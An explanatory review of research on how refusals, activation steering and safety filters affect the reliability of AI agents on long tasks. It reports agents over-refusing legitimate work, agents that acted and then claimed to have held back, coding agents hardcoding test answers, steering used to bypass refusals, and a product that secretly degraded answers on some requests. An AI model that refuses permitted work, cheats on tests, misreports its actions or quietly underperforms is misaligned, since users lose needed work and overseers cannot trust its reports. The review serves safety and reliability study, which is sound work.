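Models refuse harmful requests less often when they have tools to carry them out. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) gave eight openly available models the same harmful requests from AgentHarm with and without tools. All eight refused less often when they had the relevant tools and were told to use them than when they had no tools and answered in prose. The refusal rate fell from 94.1% to 9.6% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 93.5% to 78.0% in Gemma-4-12B. Part of the drop appeared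 when the models could see the tools but were told to answer in prose.

The models' internal activations still distinguished harmful requests from benign ones when tools were present. But refusal required a stronger signal of harm than it did in conversation, and the gap was widest for requests with the weakest signal.

If the higher threshold also applies to harmless requests that look suspicious, agents should make fewer false refusals than chatbots. Rodríguez and colleagues report refusal rates for benign requests only when the models had no tools, so their results can't confirm this. Under the plain conversational prompt, the models declined 30% to 82% of the benign requests, but many of those replies said only that the model had no way to do the task. Replies that cited harm, sometimes along with missing tools, made up 5% to 53%. The 5% figure is for Llama-3.1-70B, which often refused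 without giving a reason. In AgentAlign's tests, where the model had tools, Ministral-8B refused only 2.8% of AgentHarm's benign tasks even after safety training.

Rodríguez and colleagues also compared refusals in a single exchange with refusals over full runs. Four models refused more often in full runs, as would be expected if each step of a harmful task gave them another chance to refuse, but the other four refused less often. The average difference, regardless of direction, was 6.3 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B stood out, refusing 7.5% of the tasks in a single exchange and 31.6% in full runs.

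The two set-ups used different prompts and tools, so the comparison is rough. It also concerns requests that are harmful from the start, which a model can often judge at step 1, whereas the password test and the attack logs appear only partway through the task.

### Work left half finished

Agents wrongly proceed more often than they wrongly stop. Liu and colleagues tested 17 models on AgentAbstain, a benchmark of 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated settings. On average, the models passed 80.6% of the tasks in which they should act and 59.1% of those in which they should hold back. They therefore wrongly refused at most 19.4% of the legitimate tasks on average, and probably far fewer, because that figure also includes ordinary mistakes.

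Caution may still make models less likely to act when they should. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better at holding back (79.0%) than at acting (76.5%). Gemini 3 Flash was the most inclined to act, with 91.7% on acting and 43.6% on holding back. Across all models and types of task, higher scores on acting were weakly associated with lower scores on holding back (a correlation of −0.25). But the reasons to hold back in these tasks include missing details, contradictory instructions and broken tools as well as risky actions, so the results don't show how much of the caution comes from safety training.

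In the tasks that called for holding back, the agents refused openly or asked for clarification in 59.9% of runs. In 17.8% they withheld the action without saying so, and in 19.7% they went ahead as if nothing were wrong. In the remaining 2.6%, or 115 runs, the agent acted and then claimed to have held back. Seven models noticed a problem too late, cancelling a flight before they pointed out that the user's rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

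Stopping was the right decision in all these tasks, but the same faults would make a false refusal harder to repair. In the login job, the user needs to know that the old module is gone and that three files still depend on it. If the agent stopped silently, the user would have to discover this alone, and if it claimed to have changed nothing, the user would look for the fault elsewhere. Campbell and colleagues warn that an agent doing security work might similarly refuse a step, report the job as complete and leave the system exposed.

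The order of the steps matters too. If the agent had written the password test before it deleted the old module, the same refusal would have left a working program. An agent that raises its doubts before the first irreversible step gives the user a chance to settle them while stopping would still do little harm.

### Whether one refusal leads to another

The most direct evidence that refusals can lead to more refusals comes from an experiment by Sun and colleagues on seven openly available models. They filled the model's history with harmful requests, such as transferring all the user's money to a suspicious account, each followed by a short refusal. They then gave the model ordinary tasks and measured the share it refused.

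| Refusals in the history | 0 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0% | 0.9% | 5.4% | 12.7% | 14.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.6% | 1.1% | 8.2% | 9.4% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0% | 0.1% | 2.8% | 2.6% | 5.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.0% | 0.6% | 2.1% | 2.6% | 6.8% |
| Gemma4-4B | 15.7% | 18.1% | 19.1% | 19.8% | 20.8% |
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 0.8% | 1.1% | 1.5% | 1.6% | 1.8% |

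Twenty refusals clearly affected the two Llama models but had almost no effect on Qwen3-30B-A3B. Sun and colleagues give no margins of error for these rates, so the smallest changes may be due to chance. Size alone doesn't explain the pattern, because the 70-billion-parameter Llama was affected almost as strongly as the 8-billion-parameter one.

Refusals reinforce themselves strongly only if each one leads, on average, to at least one more. With one refusal in its history, Llama-3.1-8B refused 0.9% of ordinary tasks, so that refusal would lead to about 0.2 more over the next 20 tasks. With three in its history, it refused 5.4%, or about one in the next 20. A single refusal would therefore usually lead to no others, while a cluster of three or more might continue to produce new ones. In the worst case measured, the model refused 14.8% of tasks, and at that rate it would have only a 20% chance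 of getting through ten more without a refusal.

These estimates assume that an agent's own false refusals have the same effect as the planted ones, which nobody has tested. Sun and colleagues planted only correct refusals of harmful requests. A model could learn from them to refuse harmful requests, and then refuse a few harmless ones too. At step 30 of the login job, the history would instead contain a refusal of a legitimate request, which might teach the model to refuse legitimate work and so make the effect stronger. But the history would also contain 29 successful steps, which could make the effect weaker, since the planted refusals came with no successful work.

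Sun and colleagues replaced Qwen3-4B's tool calls with short, agreeable text. This gives some idea of what a false refusal might do, since both answer a legitimate request without doing the work. They ran the same experiment on the other six models, and after 20 such responses, accuracy on API-Bank fell by an average of 13 percentage points across all seven. Llama-3.1-8B dropped from 78.9% to 50.4% and Qwen3-30B-A3B from 88.0% to 65.5%.

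After 20 planted refusals of harmful requests, the average loss on API-Bank was 2.4 points, but Llama-3.1-8B lost 20 points and the other models gained on average. On BFCL's multi-step tasks, the average losses were closer, at about 6 points after the agreeable text and 4.3 after the refusals. So a history in which ordinary requests go without tool calls may do more harm than one in which the model refuses dangerous requests. Agreeable text caused one of the largest drops in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which hardly over-refused after the planted refusals. An experiment that planted refusals of ordinary requests would come closest to a real false refusal.

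The planted refusals also had inconsistent effects on safety. With 20 of them in the history, the models handled at least 90% of similar harmful requests safely. But on AgentHarm's harmful tasks, Qwen3-30B-A3B's safety rate dropped from 63% to 22%. Its low over-refusal rate is therefore not clear evidence that it can tell harmful tasks from ordinary ones.

### Continuing after a refusal

An agent can resume work after a refusal that was correct at the time. Zhao, Li and colleagues (*Calibration is the Bottleneck*, 2026) used BFCL conversations in which the agent temporarily lacked a tool or a detail it needed. The agent should have said so or asked for the missing detail, but some models invented a tool call instead. Zhao and colleagues replaced these calls with a fixed message declining to act, then let the conversation continue. Accuracy over the whole conversation stayed the same or improved.

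In these conversations, the next turn supplied whatever was missing, so the agent had a clear reason to start calling tools again. After a false refusal, the agent has no new reason to proceed unless the user provides one. A reply such as "this test is for my own login page" might be enough, although Campbell and colleagues' results suggest that some models treat such explanations as suspicious.

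Another remedy is to remove the refusal from the history. Zhao and colleagues tested a version of this on agents that stopped when they should have called a tool. They deleted the message in which the agent stopped, added a record of what its tools had done so far, and told the agent to try again. On the same type of task, accuracy rose by as much as 11.5 points in one model family and fell by as much as 21 points in another.

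Their program flagged every message without a tool call, so it may also have restarted agents that had good reason to stop. A program that removed only false refusals might do better, but it would need a way to recognise them. It would also have to keep the record of completed steps. Without that record, the login agent might try to edit the old module after deleting it.

### Long sessions of ordinary work

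On ordinary tool use, Sun and colleagues found no sign that models become more likely to refuse simply because a session is long. Such an effect would increase over-refusal even without an earlier refusal. They built a benchmark of 400 harmful requests in 16 simulated settings, including banking, email and file management. Before each harmful request, the agent completed between zero and 20 ordinary tasks, using real tool calls.

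All seven models became safer as they completed more tasks. Llama-3.1-8B handled 5.7% of the harmful requests safely at the start of a session and 57.8% after 20 tasks. Gemma4-26B-A4B, the safest model at the start, improved from 82.9% to 91.8%. Sun and colleagues recommend a warm-up of five to ten ordinary tasks before an agent receives requests that might be harmful.

The extra caution did not extend to ordinary tasks. After 20 completed tasks, average accuracy on both BFCL and API-Bank was within one point of its starting level. Individual models' accuracy changed by up to about eight points, and Llama-3.1-8B, the model most affected by planted refusals, improved on both tests. Replacing the completed tool calls with text replies did reduce the models' ability to use tools, so the content of the history seems to matter more than its length.

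This makes one refusal less likely to lead to more in the login job, where a single refusal follows 29 working steps. The risk is greater when a program keeps retrying the refused step, because the most recent history then contains only refusals. But the retried SecAlign agents in Li and Zhao's tests showed little sign of falling further behind as their runs went on.

BFCL and API-Bank contain ordinary tool use and little that resembles an attack. A model that becomes more careful during a session might still accept all of those tasks but refuse more borderline ones, such as the password test. Sun and colleagues measured responses to clearly harmful requests and to ordinary tasks, but not to legitimate requests that look harmful. Researchers could test whether refusals of such requests increase during a session by comparing how often an agent refuses the same legitimate security task at the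 start and again after 20 ordinary tasks.

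## Steering a model's activations while it works as an agent

A refusal stops an agent at one step, whereas steering usually affects every token the model writes, which makes it less conspicuous. Steering strong enough to prevent a dangerous action might therefore also spoil harmless ones, and the program reapplies it at every step.

### How steering works

For each token it reads or writes, a language model passes a long list of numbers, the activation, through a stack of layers. To steer a model towards refusal, a developer runs it on two sets of prompts, such as harmful and harmless requests. At a chosen layer, the developer averages the activations for each set and subtracts one average from the other:

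v = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)

While the model runs, the program adds a multiple of this direction to the activation h of every token t at that layer:

h′ₜ = hₜ + α v / ‖v‖

Dividing v by its length, ‖v‖, leaves only its direction, and α sets the strength, or dose. The remaining layers use h′ instead of h.

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for harmful prompts and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The difference is (2, 0), which scales to the unit direction (1, 0). With α = 2, steering changes a harmless activation of (1, 4) to (3, 4), so the later layers receive an activation that looks more like one from a harmful prompt.

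A steering strength that suits one model may be useless in another. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) sets the base strength to the gap between a model's activations on harmful and benign prompts, measured along the refusal direction. This gap was 7 in Mistral-7B and about 18,500 in Gemma 3 27B.

The direction may also contain more than the developer intended. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* by taking about 90% of their examples from a single topic. A direction computed from averages then pointed mostly towards that topic (cosine similarity 0.85, where 1 means the same direction), and steering scores fell by 46%. When they filtered out variation shared with other concepts, scores fell by only 12%. Harmful and harmless prompts often differ in topic too, so a refusal direction could include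 a general association with hacking, which would be unhelpful when an agent is repairing a login.

Even a clean direction may have side effects. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* proves, under certain assumptions, that steering moves activations into states that no prompt can produce. A model isn't trained on such states, which may be why steering makes its output worse, although the proof doesn't show by how much.

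### How a push can outlast its step

Models keep a key-value cache of intermediate results for the tokens they have already processed, which avoids recomputing the whole prompt for each new token. Layers above the steered one compute their cache entries from steered activations, and the model uses those entries when it processes later tokens. Steering at step 3 could therefore still influence step 40, even if the developer turned it off in between.

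The effect can also persist through the model's own text. A clumsy sentence or pointless tool call stays in the prompt and could make the next step worse, because errors in the history tend to produce more errors (self-conditioning).

Evidence is mixed on whether editing the cache steers later text. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) describes a method that does so with a single edit. In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) instead changed the activations at paragraph breaks in a model's reasoning. Repeated changes didn't lose their effect, but the altered cache entries alone barely affected later tokens. A likely reason is that Vitenko altered only one token per paragraph, which leaves most of the cache unchanged.

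Steering an agent at every token would alter almost all of its key-value cache. If the effects of earlier steering stored in the cache added to each new intervention, the effective steering strength would rise during a run, and any loss of reliability could compound. Researchers could test this by pausing a run, recomputing the cache without steering while leaving the text unchanged, and checking whether the agent improves.

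### The cost in single answers

In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) measured how steering affects ordinary question answering. They used Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire that finds and adjusts a model's internal features associated with a described behaviour. They applied it to two Llama models for 14 behaviours, such as being concise, funny or authoritative, and compared it with asking for the behaviour in the prompt. The models reasoned through 171 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and another model rated the coherence of their reasoning on a scale up to 5.

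| Method | Accuracy, Llama 8B | Coherence, Llama 8B | Accuracy, Llama 70B | Coherence, Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 64.1% | 4.6 | 85.5% | 4.9 |
| Prompting | 66.25% | 4.6 | 86.88% | 4.9 |
| Auto Steer | 46.28% | 2.2 | 73.42% | 3.9 |
| Both | 52.9% | 2.5 | 79.0% | 4.4 |

Auto Steer lowered the smaller model's accuracy by about 18 percentage points and the larger model's by about 12. The larger model kept 86% of its original accuracy. If steering reduced every step's success rate by the same proportion, a workflow of ten dependent steps would succeed only 22% as often as it did without steering.

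That calculation only points to a possible risk, because an exam question isn't a step in a workflow and the loss of accuracy varied greatly between behaviours. On the 8B model, steering towards conciseness left accuracy at 60.8%, while steering towards an "educational" style cut it to 24.7%. The 14 behaviours included being misleading but not refusal, so the study tests a steering method rather than a safety measure.

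Much of the accuracy loss seems to come from the way Auto Steer intervenes rather than from the behaviours themselves, since prompting for the same behaviours didn't reduce accuracy. Prompting also changed the models' behaviour less, which could explain part of the difference. But on the 8B model, combining prompting with Auto Steer changed behaviour more than Auto Steer alone and reduced accuracy less.

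Sprejer and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it lacked the required answer tag, and an agent's tool calls have to follow an even stricter format. The steered 70B model usually wrote coherent text, but some of its answers were very incoherent. A chatbot's user can ask again after such an answer, whereas an agent might act on it.

### From chat to agent use

Developers usually choose a steering strength by testing it in chat. An agent's prompt also contains tool descriptions, formatting rules and tool results, and the same strength may have a different effect there. Pinto (2026) tested this in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* by raising the strength in small steps in both settings. The agent setting used a ReAct loop with dummy tools that returned fixed results.

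Pinto fitted an S-shaped curve to the results in each setting and compared the midpoints, the doses at which steering had half its full effect. Steering was meant to bring out a behaviour in the "induce" tests and to suppress refusal in the "bypass" tests.

| Model and test | Midpoint in chat | Midpoint as an agent | Agent dose as a share of chat dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, induce | 4.84 | 5.85 | 121% |
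| Qwen2.5-3B, induce | 17.8 | 17.5 | 99% |
| OLMo-2-7B, bypass | 17.9 | 12.4 | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, induce | 33.0 | 20.6 | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B, induce | 2,320 | 1,434 | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, bypass | 17.0 | 6.2 | 36% |

A dose chosen in chat would therefore be too weak for the Llama agent and stronger than necessary for the Gemma agent. The Llama result is less certain because its confidence interval included zero when Pinto restricted the range of doses.

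Earlier work, including Pinto's own, had summarised the change with a single ratio, the effect in the agent divided by the effect in chat at the same dose. Pinto found that this ratio depended heavily on the dose. It ranged from 0.07 to 1.11 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 10.05 to 0.84 for the induce test on Qwen2.5-7B, so either model could look more or less sensitive as an agent than in chat.

A ratio near 1 can also be misleading, because the two settings may still require different doses. Llama needed a higher dose as an agent and Qwen needed a lower one, yet the ratio was 1.00 for Llama at a dose of 9 and 1.04 for Qwen at a dose of 53. Both doses were well above the midpoints. At doses that high, steering has most of its effect in either setting, so the difference between the curves nearly disappears.

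Pinto also tried to predict how far the midpoint would move in a new model, but the prediction failed, so for now a developer would have to measure the shift in each model. Too high a dose can disrupt the agent. In an induce test on OLMo-2-7B (not shown in the table), the agent's response was almost complete at a dose of 30 but vanished at 43, after its output had become incoherent.

Pinto, an independent researcher, was the study's only author and used models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. The dummy tools had no real task behind them, so Pinto measured how strongly steering changed behaviour, but not whether an agent could still finish its work. The program recomputed the cache at every turn, so the results don't show what happens when the effects of earlier steering remain in it.

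### Steering and tool calls

Gupta and colleagues examined the harm to legitimate work more directly. They gave five models harmful and benign requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, with five tools for each field. Without steering, the models made unsafe calls on 11% to 54% of harmful requests. Gupta and colleagues then added the refusal direction at increasing strengths.

In Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-70B, the dose that removed nearly all unsafe calls also removed 87% to 90% of calls on benign requests. In Gemma 3 27B, the highest dose that still produced coherent text cut unsafe calls from 12% to 4% but removed 82% of benign calls. Steering worked better in Qwen3-14B, where unsafe calls fell from 54% to 24% and the share of benign requests that led to a call fell from 66% to 48%. However, a dose high enough to remove nearly all of Qwen3-14B's unsafe calls garbled half its output.

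Weaker steering had smaller side effects. One setting reduced Mistral's unsafe calls from 27% to 17% without changing its benign tool use. Another cut Command-R-7B's unsafe calls from 12% to 4%, but raised its refusals of benign requests from 3% to 18%.

These results suggest that the refusal direction mainly controls whether a model acts, not how safely it acts. More than half of the calls that steered models still made were unsafe, except where the models had almost stopped calling tools. This kind of steering suits agents poorly, because a message without a tool call usually ends the loop. Qwen kept 73% of its benign calls at the dose above. If each call in a job independently had a 73% chance of being made, only about 20% of jobs that need five calls would have all five.

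The real pattern could be quite different. Each test covered a single response, and steering may always suppress the same kinds of call, which would make some jobs fail and leave others unaffected. Gupta and colleagues also counted whether the model made any call on a benign request, not whether the call was correct, so they could have missed calls with damaged arguments. Their directions may also have been unusually harmful. Only Command-R's direction passed a standard check of how much removing a direction disrupts the model's handling of ordinary text.

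Losing a tool call matters more in some tasks than in others. In *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) tried to stop models from using tools unnecessarily. They steered the model's activations only at the marker where it starts a new section and chooses between reasoning and using a tool. On maths questions, Llama-3.1-8B's average tool calls per question fell from 1.93 to 0.35, while its accuracy fell only from 51.0% to 48.3%. On questions about recent events, which often require a search, calls fell from 2.05 to 1.50 and accuracy fell from 56% to 45%.

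Missing searches can't explain all of that second kind of loss. On questions about recent events, Mistral-Nemo made about as many calls per question with steering (1.20) as without it (1.19), yet its accuracy fell from 59% to 47%. Accuracy also fell when Chen and colleagues altered the activations to encourage tool use instead. The intervention itself may have harmed the models' work, but the prompts could also be responsible, because the steered models had to start each turn with a special heading, while the baseline appears to have used an earlier team's prompt without that rule.

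The experiment closest to real agent work concerns coding agents that cheat, for example by hardcoding the answers a test expects. *Steering Away From Shortcuts*, a UC San Diego thesis, subtracted a "cheating direction" from a coding model's activations on 103 tasks. Without steering, the model cheated on 7.8% of tasks and legitimately solved 23.3%.

| Steering | Cheating | Legitimate solutions |
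|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | 23.3% |
| Only while reading the prompt | 3.8% | 12.6% |
| Throughout | 1.0% | 13.5% |

Steering prevented roughly four to seven cases of cheating, a welcome drop in apparent success, but it also prevented about ten legitimate solutions. Steering only while the model read the prompt reduced legitimate solutions about as much as steering throughout, so the effect must have carried over into the text that followed.

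The comparison between the two forms of steering is less reliable. On the tasks where the model was most inclined to cheat, it never cheated and solved 31.3% of tasks when steered during reading, but cheated on 6.3% and solved 50% when steered throughout. This reverses the order of the two methods on cheating, and the percentages are consistent with a group of only 16 tasks.

### Steering only when triggered

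If steering does most of its damage on harmless steps, an obvious remedy is not to steer on those steps. *CLEAR* uses a gate to avoid applying an added set of weights on harmless steps, and conditional steering avoids changing activations on them.

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, decide separately for each token. They first measure how far the token's activation lies along the desired direction, which gives a number ρ. If ρ is below a threshold m, they move the activation to a target position s:

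h′ = h + (s − ρ)u if ρ < m, and h′ = h otherwise,

where u is the direction scaled to length 1. With a direction of (1, 0), a threshold of 2 and a target of 3, the activation (1, 4) becomes (3, 4), while (2.5, 4) stays as it is. A second version, called mirroring, makes smaller corrections to tokens that are only just below the threshold.

These methods were tested on Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B, with system prompts that told the models to be dishonest or dismissive. Steering every token restored honesty and compassion but lowered scores on three tests of general ability. Mirroring preserved general ability best. The first conditional method did nearly as well, except when it steered Llama towards honesty. Then, activations from ordinary exam questions fell near or below the threshold, so the method also steered text unrelated to lying.

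A detector can also flag decisions the model would have got right. Li and Li (2026), in *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, studied models of 3.8 to 9 billion parameters that had to choose between calling a tool, answering directly, asking a question and declining. Their detector read the model's activations and predicted what kind of mistake it was about to make. If the prediction was confident enough, the program reran the decision while steering the model towards the correct choice.

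On Qwen2.5-7B, this steering corrected 92 decisions and broke 13. On Phi-3.5-mini, it broke 52 of the 93 correct decisions it touched but still produced a net gain of 55, so it must have fixed about 107 wrong ones. That trade-off is worthwhile for a model that makes many mistakes, but not for an agent that is already right at almost every step. Suppose the detector fired on one correct step in 20 and the steering broke 56% of those, as it did on Phi. Only 24% of 50-step workflows would then finish without a broken step.

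A better detector might not be enough. Vitenko trained one to predict whether a model's next check of its own reasoning would turn a wrong answer into a right one. It scored a useful check higher than another step 84% of the time, but neither of two attempts at selective steering balanced accuracy and length better than steering at every paragraph break. Li and Li likewise found that the layers where they could best detect a mistake weren't necessarily the ones where steering corrected it.

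### Many turns and long tasks

Steering can also do harm gradually, by making a model repeat itself. Herbster and colleagues had steered models talk with unsteered copies playing the user. In the honesty test, the steered model had to admit to past failures over 5 turns, and in the compassion test it had to support a distressed person over 10. Steering every token produced the most repetition in both tests. It also made the text less coherent over the 10 turns, while text from the conditional methods remained coherent. Mirroring caused the least extra repetition, and in the 5-turn test its repetition stayed close to that of the unsteered honest model.

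Xenos and colleagues ran longer conversations of 20 turns and kept the cache from one turn to the next. Ordinary mean-difference steering fell from 36% to 10% on a score that requires both the intended trait and fluent text, because the model got stuck repeating itself. Steering with their filtered direction stayed at 80%.

These loops look more like a self-reinforcing loss than any other evidence on steering, since each repeated phrase gives the model another example to copy. A cleaner steering direction can prevent them. An agent with the same fault might rerun a failed command until its budget runs out. But both studies measured conversation, where the model has no files to break and no tool results to correct it. Neither study separated the effect of the cache from that of the text.

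Herbster and colleagues also applied honesty steering in Among Us, a game in which impostors lie to the rest of the crew. When they steered only the impostors, the crew's win rate rose from 49% to 95% with the first conditional method and to 80% with mirroring. This shows that steering can work over a long interaction, but it is little evidence about reliability, because an impostor would lose whether steering had made it honest or incompetent.

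None of these studies varies task length, and no published study appears to have compared the same agent with and without steering on both short and long workflows. The number of turns in a conversation is a poor substitute for workflow length, because a model can give a good tenth reply even if its ninth was wrong.

Vitenko tested the direction, which was designed to make models check their work less, on problems of increasing difficulty. On the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy fell by 0.8 percentage points on grade-school maths and 3.1 points on harder maths. On competition problems it fell by 3 to 7 points in models of every size. Harder problems usually take more steps of reasoning, so a loss at each step could produce this pattern, though the evidence is indirect. But harder problems also give a model more mistakes to catch, and this steering suppressed the checks that might have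 caught them. For an agent, fewer checks would mean a lower r, the share of its errors that it repairs.

### The hidden safeguards in Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, steering briefly became an announced part of a widely available product. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June with a system card, a document on the model's abilities and safety. In it, Anthropic disclosed that the model would secretly become less effective when a request concerned frontier model development, such as building the systems used to train large language models. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) reproduces the original passage, which lists altering the prompt, steering vectors and efficient fine-tuning as possible methods. A steering vector is the direction v described above, and applying it only to certain requests is conditional steering.

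Anthropic expected the measures to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations, and to have "minimal behavioral impact" beyond the intended loss of effectiveness. Experiments on open models give some reason to doubt that steering would be so precise, but Anthropic didn't say which method it used for which requests, or at what strength.

It gave two reasons for limiting this kind of help. It feared that Fable would speed up other developers building equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards. Its terms of service, which already banned using Claude to develop competing models, also did little to stop developers willing to break them.

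The passage doesn't explain why the limits had to be secret. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* suggests that a visible block helps attackers because they can vary a prompt until the block disappears, whereas they learn little from a slightly worse answer. It adds that this explanation is weakened by Anthropic's use of visible measures for cybersecurity and biology, where misuse seems more dangerous.

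Much of the criticism was about the secrecy. The same essay argues that users can't report false positives they don't know about, so Anthropic would lose the complaints that had helped it improve earlier filters. It adds that safety researchers, whose work often resembles frontier development, couldn't tell whether the limits applied to them. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, the programmer Willison (2026) objected to a model that silently corrupts its replies to slow down research.

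Others objected to the restriction itself. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) quotes Jeremy Howard of Fast AI, who argued that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own frontier research while hampering everyone else's, and that this would increase the imbalance of power. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the system card, calls the restriction legitimate but the original way of enforcing it a serious mistake.

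Anthropic ended the secrecy within about two days. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Goldman. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* points out that the restriction itself remained. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), revised on 11 June, a flagged request in Anthropic's apps now visibly falls back to an Opus model. For developers who call the model from their own programs, the request is by default blocked with a stated reason. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the new classifiers.

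Hidden steering could harm a long workflow much like the false success messages in Pakhomov and colleagues' experiment. If steering weakens an agent's work at step 30 without any visible sign, neither the agent nor the user has a reason to check that step, and later steps build on the weakened work.

The 0.03% figure is also a poor guide to how often the safeguards affected the organisations concerned. If those organisations sent 0.1% of all traffic, the safeguards would have affected about 30% of their requests, and if they sent 1%, the share would have been 3%. Even at 3%, if the affected requests were spread at random, 95% of jobs with 100 requests would have included at least one. They would probably have clustered in jobs about model training, leaving most other jobs unaffected. Neither Anthropic's description of the safeguards nor the critics' accounts include measurements of how the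 safeguards affected workflows.

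## Filters that block a request or switch to a weaker model

When Anthropic dropped Fable 5's hidden safeguards, it replaced them with the kind of filter it already used for cybersecurity and biology. A filter doesn't change the model, so an agent works normally on every step the filter doesn't flag. How much a filter reduces reliability over a long workflow depends on how often it flags harmless steps and what happens to the run after a flag.

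### How a filter decides

A filter gives each exchange a score for how likely it is to be harmful and acts if the score reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also flags more harmless ones. Because harmful requests are rare, even an accurate filter can flag mostly harmless ones. For example, if one request in 10,000 is harmful, a filter that catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones will flag about ten harmless requests for every harmful one.

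Filters check the input before the model answers, the output while the model is writing, or both. When a filter flags something, it stops the answer before it starts or cuts it off partway through. The provider can then refuse the request or switch to a weaker model.

In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), researchers at Anthropic wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and prohibited kinds of content, and trained an input filter and an output filter on examples of both that a language model had generated. The filters targeted help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. The newer filters in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. At that rate, a job with 300 requests would still have a 14% chance of at least one refusal if refusals occurred at random.

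The successor saves computing power by running a cheap check on everything and an expensive one only on suspicious traffic. Fable 5's cybersecurity filter works the same way, according to Anthropic's system card. A probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, screens all traffic. It passes anything suspicious to a separate language model, which considers the probe's result when deciding whether to block the conversation. If the probe flagged 5% of harmless requests and the second model confirmed 2% of those flags, the combined false positive rate would be 0.1%.

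OpenAI has used similar methods. Its system card for GPT-5 (2025) describes a fast classifier that flags biology-related content and a second model that checks whether the content is dangerous. When OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it warned that it might reroute requests resembling risky cybersecurity work to the older GPT-5.2, and that this could affect legitimate security professionals. Both companies let vetted professionals apply for looser restrictions.

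### One flag in a long session

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes what happens when filters flag content in Fable 5 and its successors, 5.1 and 5.2. The filters check every request and everything the model reads, including files, web search results and data from connected services, so text the user never typed can trigger a block.

Suppose that at step 12 of 50, the login agent searches for advice on locking accounts and opens a web page that contains a password-guessing script. If the cybersecurity filter flags the page, Claude Code by default reruns the request on Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. It notifies the user and keeps using Opus for the rest of the conversation, including the remaining 38 steps, even if none of them is suspicious.

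The user can switch back to Fable, but the page is still in the prompt and may trigger the filter again. Anthropic advises editing the previous message before retrying, but this helps less when the flagged text came from a page the agent found itself.

Other settings interrupt the work more. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses. Anthropic's API, its interface for developers, blocks the request unless the developer has configured a fallback. The API returns a blocked request with status code 200, which normally signals success, so a program that checks only for error codes might treat the block as a finished answer and end the job. Opus also has its own filters, so a configured fallback can fail too.

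Early users found Fable 5's cybersecurity filter easy to trigger. SC Media's *Mythos level Fable model released to public* quotes Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM, complaining that Fable rejected harmless tasks such as reading a blog post. Another security specialist, Matt Suiche, found that asking for secure code triggered the filter. A user who asked the login agent for secure code could therefore have lost access to Fable at step 1.

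The table shows how much the response to a flag could matter. In this example, the strong model fails one step in 1,000, the weaker model fails two in 1,000, and the filter wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the strong model's steps. The example assumes that neither model repairs its errors and that switching itself does no damage.

| Steps | No filter | Weaker model does only the flagged step | Weaker model does the rest of the run | Run stops |
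|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| 100 | 90.5% | 90.5% | 90.1% | 81.9% |
| 500 | 60.6% | 60.6% | 55.1% | 36.8% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 36.7% | 27.0% | 13.5% |

Stopping the run is a severe per-step loss. Handing a single step to the weaker model has almost no effect on the success rate. A permanent switch has little effect over 100 steps but removes about a quarter of the successes over 1,000, because one flag raises the failure rate of every later step. This resembles a self-reinforcing loss, except that in this example a run can't do worse than one done entirely by the weaker model. The loss reinforces itself more directly if the user switches back to the stronger model and the flagged text, still in the prompt, triggers the filter again.

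### From sessions to long runs

At launch, Anthropic reported that Fable 5's filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That average is compatible with very different rates for long runs, because a session can be one question or a day's work, and some subjects may trigger the filters more than others. If a typical session had ten calls to the model and the filters triggered at random, a 5% rate per session would mean that they triggered at least once in 79% of 300-call runs. If they triggered almost entirely on security and biology work, a 300-call run on payroll software might never trigger one, while a run on malware almost always would.

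The filters flagged a much higher share of runs in tests of long or technical tasks. The table's figures for the Intelligence Index and Agents' Last Exam come from *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, and the others come from Anthropic.

| Work | Model | Share with at least one flag |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' sessions at launch | Fable 5 | Under 5% |
| Intelligence Index, a mix of ten tests | Fable 5 | About 8% of tasks |
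| Terminal-Bench 2.1, command-line work | Fable 5 | 20.9% of attempts |
| Agents' Last Exam, long agent tasks | Fable 5 | About 35% of tasks |
| ProgramBench, rebuilding software | Fable 5.1 | 72% of runs |
| ExploitBench, writing exploits | Fable 5 | 99% of runs |

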